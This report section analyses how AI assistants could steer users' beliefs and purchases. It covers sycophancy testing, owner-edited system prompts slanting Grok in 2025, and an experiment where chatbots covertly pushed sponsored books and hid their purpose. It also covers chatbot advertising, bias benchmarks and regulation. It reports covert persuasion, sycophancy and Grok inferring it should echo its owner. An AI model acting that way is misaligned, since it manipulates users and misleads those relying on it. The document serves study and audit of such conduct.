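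Visible sources are useful even though most people ignore them. If 100,000 people get the same wrong answer and a quarter of them open the links, 25,000 have a chance to spot the mistake. If one in 1,000 of those people reports it, the company receives 25 reports and can fix the answer for everyone else. This works only if the links lead to the evidence and the company reads its reports. A developer can test the links by planting errors in test answers and counting how many people catch them with and without links. Asking people whether they like the links is not enough, because Marchal and colleagues warn that the presence of an explanation can itself make people overconfident in an answer.

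A test for sycophancy can ask the assistant the same factual question several times, with the user claiming a different opinion each time, and check whether the facts in the answer change. The tester should also push back on correct answers, sometimes with a good reason and sometimes with none. If the tester never gave a good reason, a system that never changed its answers would get a perfect score. Companies that train models on users' ratings should check these results separately, since the ratings may reward sycophancy.

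Varied systems help only if they make different mistakes. In simulations by Lu and colleagues, giving each member of a mixed crowd an independent AI verdict instead of a shared one raised the crowd's accuracy from 85% to 99% when the AI was strong, and from 77% to 88% when it was weak. Real assistants are not independent, because they learn from much of the same text. Researchers can measure the overlap in their errors by asking several assistants the same questions. Suppose two assistants are each wrong on 5% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.25% of questions, and a user who also asked the second assistant would discover 95% of the first one's errors. If both are wrong on 3% of questions, the correlation between their errors is (0.03 − 0.0025) / 0.0475, or about 0.58, and the user would discover only 40% of the first one's errors.

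## What the forecast implies for limits on persuasion

An assistant that makes no factual errors can still steer people, for example by giving three good arguments for one side and a weak one for the other. Rules about honesty cover part of this, but people disagree about what a complete answer should include on many political and commercial questions. Limiting persuasion therefore requires separate rules that depend on who is steering and what they stand to gain.

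### Who might steer

The company that owns an assistant can change its hidden instructions or its training to favour a policy, a candidate or the company itself. An advertiser can pay to have its products recommended. A government can order companies to favour its views, or use its power as a customer. A US executive order of July 2025 on "woke AI", for example, requires federal agencies to buy only models that meet the administration's standard of neutrality. A model can also favour one side without anyone intending it, because of the text it was trained on or the answers that people rated highly during training.

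The temptation to sell influence over purchases should grow roughly in line with AI's share, because twice as many shopping conversations give a company about twice as much to sell. The temptation to influence votes grows less evenly, because it depends on how many contests the influence could reverse. In the earlier ballot measure example, a slanted answer changed the gap between yes and no votes by about a quarter of a point, which would reverse very few contests. In the central forecast, AI's share of voters' election episodes rises from 2% to 5.4% by 2030. If the number of people who ask about the measure rises in proportion, the gap would change by 0.7 points. In the high forecast it would change by 2.2 points, and many more contests are that close.

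An owner also has more customers to lose as its assistant becomes more popular. A government doesn't risk losing customers, and it can put pressure on a few AI companies more easily than on hundreds of newspapers, so the temptation to use AI for persuasion may grow most for governments. A model's own leanings don't depend on temptation, but they do more harm as more of what people believe reaches them through AI.

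Outsiders can also try to steer an assistant by publishing web pages for it to find. Velez and colleagues note that political campaigns have begun to do this, and think that biased sources could have larger effects than the hidden instructions in their experiment.

### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on his social network, X. On a Wednesday in May 2025, it began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Musk had often made similar claims, which the South African government strongly denies. Newsday (2025) reports that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?", and got an answer about attacks on white farmers.

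Nearly two days after the trouble began, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". It said an employee had broken company policy by directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, and to stop staff from changing them without review. In February, it had also blamed an employee for instructing Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

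People noticed the May change quickly because it worked so badly. Golbeck thought someone had written the reply into Grok's instructions and made it appear far more often than intended. If Grok had given the same reply only to people who asked about South Africa, far fewer would have suspected anything.

A later change was harder to detect. Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025 xAI told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased, and users complained that its answers had moved to the right. To check, the New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by July 11, answers to more than half of the questions had moved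 to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. So an owner can shift a chatbot's answers with a few sentences, but not very precisely. xAI's promise to publish its prompts probably made this kind of test easier.

Grok also developed a leaning that xAI says it did not intend. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that the model had inferred it should agree with the company or its owner. xAI then instructed it to rely on its own analysis.

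### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well a chatbot can sell. They had 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. A random fifth of the books people saw were sponsored, so someone picking blindly would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time. The detection score in the next table is the share of the books each person named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged across all participants, with zero for anyone who noticed no promotion.

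| How people met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argued for them and hid that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

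The instruction to persuade accounts for almost all of the difference between 22% and 61%, because a chatbot that only listed the sponsored books first did little better than the search engine. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no clear difference between them.

The warning and labels lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points. The margin of error is about 6.8 points, so disclosure could have had no effect or reduced the share by as much as 12 points. The researchers recruited the two groups about three weeks apart, which makes the comparison less reliable. Salvi and colleagues conclude that disclosure is necessary but far from sufficient. That seems fair, since more than half of the people who knew about the promotion still chose a sponsored book.

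Telling the chatbot to hide its purpose roughly halved the detection score but also cut the share of people who chose a sponsored book by a third. A company that wants to avoid getting caught therefore gives up some of its influence. The same tradeoff appeared in the experiment on basic income.

The chatbot tactics most closely associated with choosing a sponsored book were adding warnings about unsponsored books and describing those books flatly. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so the tactics may not have caused the choices. But a reader told only that one thriller is gripping and another "may feel slow" has no false statement to object to.

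The experiment had low stakes, with a single shopping session and books that cost $7.40 on average. People would probably be more careful when buying a car. But a real advertiser would promote products that suited the customer, which should make persuasion easier. Suppose the 39-point difference between search and persuasion held for all purchases, and one conversation settled each purchase. Sellers could then redirect 1.6 of every 100 purchases at AI's present 4% share of information about purchases, and five of every 100 at the share in the central forecast for 2030.

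### Advertising in assistants today

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, for American adults on its free service and its cheapest subscription, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By the end of August, it was earning advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 advertisers in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Advertising revenue is still less than a dollar a year for each weekly user, so OpenAI has good reason to increase it.

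Google has shown ads with some of its AI summaries since 2024, while Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads.

A language model helps choose ChatGPT's advertisements by working out what the user wants from several turns of conversation, and an auction then decides which advertisement appears, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that this process runs separately from the system that writes the answer. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that advertisements would not influence answers and would always carry a label, and that it would keep them away from health, mental health and politics during the test.

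The book experiment suggests that keeping advertisements out of answers limits persuasion much more than labelling them does. Labels lowered how often people chose sponsored books from 61% to 56%, while removing the arguments for those books lowered it to 27%. But OpenAI also said that users might soon be able to ask an advertisement questions before buying. If its replies argued for the product, the conversation would be closer to the condition with labels than to the one without arguments.

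*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust a model's answers if the company trained it to earn advertising revenue, and how every sensitive topic could be recognised among billions of personal questions. Outsiders could test the first concern by sending the same shopping questions from accounts with and without advertisements and counting how often advertisers' products appear in the answers themselves. A difference would suggest that the advertising system was not fully separate from the one that writes the answers. If both sets of answers favoured advertisers, the outsiders would need to compare them with answers from before the company started advertising.

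### Judging influence that isn't deception

A conversation that changes someone's mind about tax policy may have informed or manipulated them, and the size of the change doesn't show which. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing AI's influence with that of a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens give their opinions, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree, and give their opinions again. People who disagree about tax policy may still agree that this is a fair way to change one's mind.

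The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. About half concerned how chatbots should behave, and the others included giving every adult $1,000 a month. The researchers then had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models, none of which had been told to persuade. Three quarters of the participants discussed one of 12 groups of proposals, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest discussed travel.

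Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after conversations with AI. The pattern was unlikely to be due to chance, and it did not appear among people who talked about travel. The six models had similar effects, even though people liked some much more than others.

Unlike deliberation, though, the conversations did not bring people's views closer together. In the polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale. After conversations with AI, it grew by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, since a chatbot is less likely than a fellow citizen to disagree, but they did not test this.

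The benchmark also has a mathematical weakness, because adding the same amount to a model's effect on every question doesn't change the correlation. Suppose deliberation changes support for three proposals by +1, 0 and −1 points. A model that changes it by +3, +2 and +1 has a perfect correlation with deliberation, but it raises support for a proposal that citizens liked less after discussing it. A model whose effects were ten times as large as those of deliberation could also get a perfect score. A better benchmark would also report the average difference from deliberation on each question.

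Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Experts still have to decide what goes into the briefing material, and all the data are American. Polls go out of date, so the researchers left out immigration. A model's answers may also differ from a deliberative poll's results because the model has better information. The researchers therefore advise against training models to match the polls, and recommend looking closely at individual questions where the two differ.

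Examining a model's answers costs less than measuring people's opinions. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay in favour of a policy and one for an essay against it. An AI grader judged whether a model had put equal effort into both. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, two Claude models in 94% and 95%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. A model can write equally good essays for both sides and still lean one way when someone asks what is true, so Grok's high score doesn't contradict the New York Times. Anthropic, which makes Claude, designed the test and used Claude as the main grader, so other organisations should repeat it.

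OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier, with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any political bias, but that is a share of all answers, including recipes and computer code. If about 4% of conversations are political, as Zu found in public collections, up to one in 400 political answers could be biased. Both tests are about a year old, and newer models have replaced the ones they covered.

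An assistant should also put accuracy ahead of even-handedness when a factual question has a clear answer. Giving equal space to both sides of whether vaccines cause autism would mislead people.

Another way to judge influence is to tell people about it and see whether they change their minds. In the book experiment, people could keep their book or take $1 instead, and between 30% and 39% in each group kept it. When they learned which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion and about one point in the search group. So perhaps one in seven people in the persuasion groups who had kept a book, promoted or not, changed their minds. Most stood by their choice, though they may have disliked admitting a mistake.

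### Hidden arguments and slanted answers

The eight-week field experiment is the best evidence that covert persuasion is a minor risk, at least when a company slips arguments into conversations about other things. Chances to do this are rare. On the researchers' platform, economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, immigration in 0.3%, and abortion in 0.04%. A company that pushed harder would also make its product worse. When Velez and colleagues scored replies with a model that predicts which ones users prefer, openly persuasive replies scored 0.41 standard deviations below the subtle ones.

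They also point out that covert arguments have to appear in the text, where auditors can find them. A company that tried to push users left or right in general, rather than on one issue, would leave evidence in many more answers.

A slanted answer to a question the user did ask, as in the social media test, avoids most of these obstacles, though few people ask assistants about politics. For the ballot measure, we estimated earlier that slanted answers would move 12,600 voters and covert arguments 30,000, but the first number should grow faster. If the number of people who ask rises with AI's share of election episodes, slanted answers would move about 34,000 voters in 2030. The reach of covert arguments depends on how many people use the assistant at all, which has less room to grow. If usage rose from 30% to 40% of voters, covert arguments would move 40,000, or about 22,000 if only a third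 of users saw one, as in the first five weeks of the experiment.

These estimates are too rough to settle the matter, but the case for worrying more about slanted answers than about hidden arguments is stronger outside politics. People who ask which book or mattress to buy often have no firm opinion, and the book experiment found a far larger effect on their choices than any political conversation is likely to have on votes. Grok's history also supports focusing on slanted answers. Users noticed its unprompted claims about South Africa within a day, while a newspaper needed 41 survey questions to measure the shift in its political answers. Developers and auditors should therefore put most of their effort into the answers people ask for. Searching for hidden arguments is still worthwhile because it takes little effort.

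### The rules so far

In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI asks its models to help users make their own decisions and to avoid "steering users with an agenda". The *Model Spec* (2025) makes objectivity the default but lets users and developers override many defaults, so a business can build a debating app that argues one side. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also commits never to use system messages to make ChatGPT less objective, and to write answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue. The first promise would rule out what happened to Grok in May 2025, but outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI is keeping it unless the company publishes those messages.

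Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, allows Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. Under the constitution, it is a warning sign if Claude would not want to disclose how it is influencing someone, or expects the person to be upset if they found out. Businesses that build on Claude can restrict what it discusses, but they may not have it manipulate users against the users' own interests. By default, Claude keeps its opinions on divisive political questions to itself.

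Companies' safety frameworks, which set out when a model is too dangerous to release without more protection, treat persuasion differently. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. OpenAI would not release a model if its risk in any of these areas was still above "medium" after safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would instead address the risk through its instructions to models, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

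There is a good argument for this change, since a model's power to persuade in a laboratory is weak evidence of its effect on an election. But the change also removed the only point at which OpenAI would have had to hold back a model because of evidence about persuasion.

Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for "harmful manipulation", which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold "exploratory". To test for such manipulation, it randomly assigns people either to talk to a model that tries to steer them or to a comparison group without AI. It then measures how often the model uses manipulative tactics and whether they work.

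The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists manipulation as a form of misuse, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks. This category suits a propagandist who gets hold of a powerful model, but is a poor fit for a slant that the model's owner chose or that arose in training. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) also criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

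The European Union has the strictest law. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique substantially impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

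These conditions make the ban narrow. A chatbot that talked someone into a $7 book would probably not cause significant harm. A slanted answer about a ballot measure might not significantly harm any one voter either, even if it changed the result. The Act covers harm to groups as well as individuals, but regulators would still have to show that the answer was manipulative rather than just one-sided.

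### Measures for each level of AI's share

The next table matches measures to the low, central and high estimates for 2030. The first two rows use the calculations for the ballot measure and the book experiment. In the other rows, each column adds to the measures in the one before it.

| | Low: AI writes 8% of all episodes | Central: 20% | High: 38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the gap between yes and no votes from a slanted answer | 0.2 points | 0.7 points | 2.2 points |
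| Purchases redirected if answers argue for sponsors | 1 in 100 | 5 in 100 | 13 in 100 |
| Owner | Publish system prompts, and let nobody change them alone | Outside auditors repeat the same political questions every month | Auditors can also inspect training |
| Advertiser | Keep advertisements out of answers | Compare answers from accounts with and without advertisements | The law separates recommendations from advertising sales |
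| Government | Companies publish official requests to change answers | An independent body reviews the requests | The law forbids officials to order slanted answers |
| Model's own leanings | Test answers for even-handedness before release | Measure effects on users' opinions every year | Measure them before every major update |

The measures in the first column are cheap, and companies have already promised some of them. They are also easier to adopt early. A company that earns a dollar a year per user from advertising can afford to keep sponsors out of its answers, but one that depends on selling recommendations would find it much harder to stop. The legal separation between recommending and selling that Salvi and colleagues propose appears only in the last column because it would force companies to reorganise.

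Measuring how slanted AI answers affect opinion is practical if researchers study the people who ask AI about a ballot measure. A slanted answer moves these people's support by seven points, and researchers would need about 800 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. The same slant moves support in the whole electorate by only 0.13 points, which would take about 2.5 million people in each group to detect. Regulators who wait for evidence from election results will therefore probably never get it.
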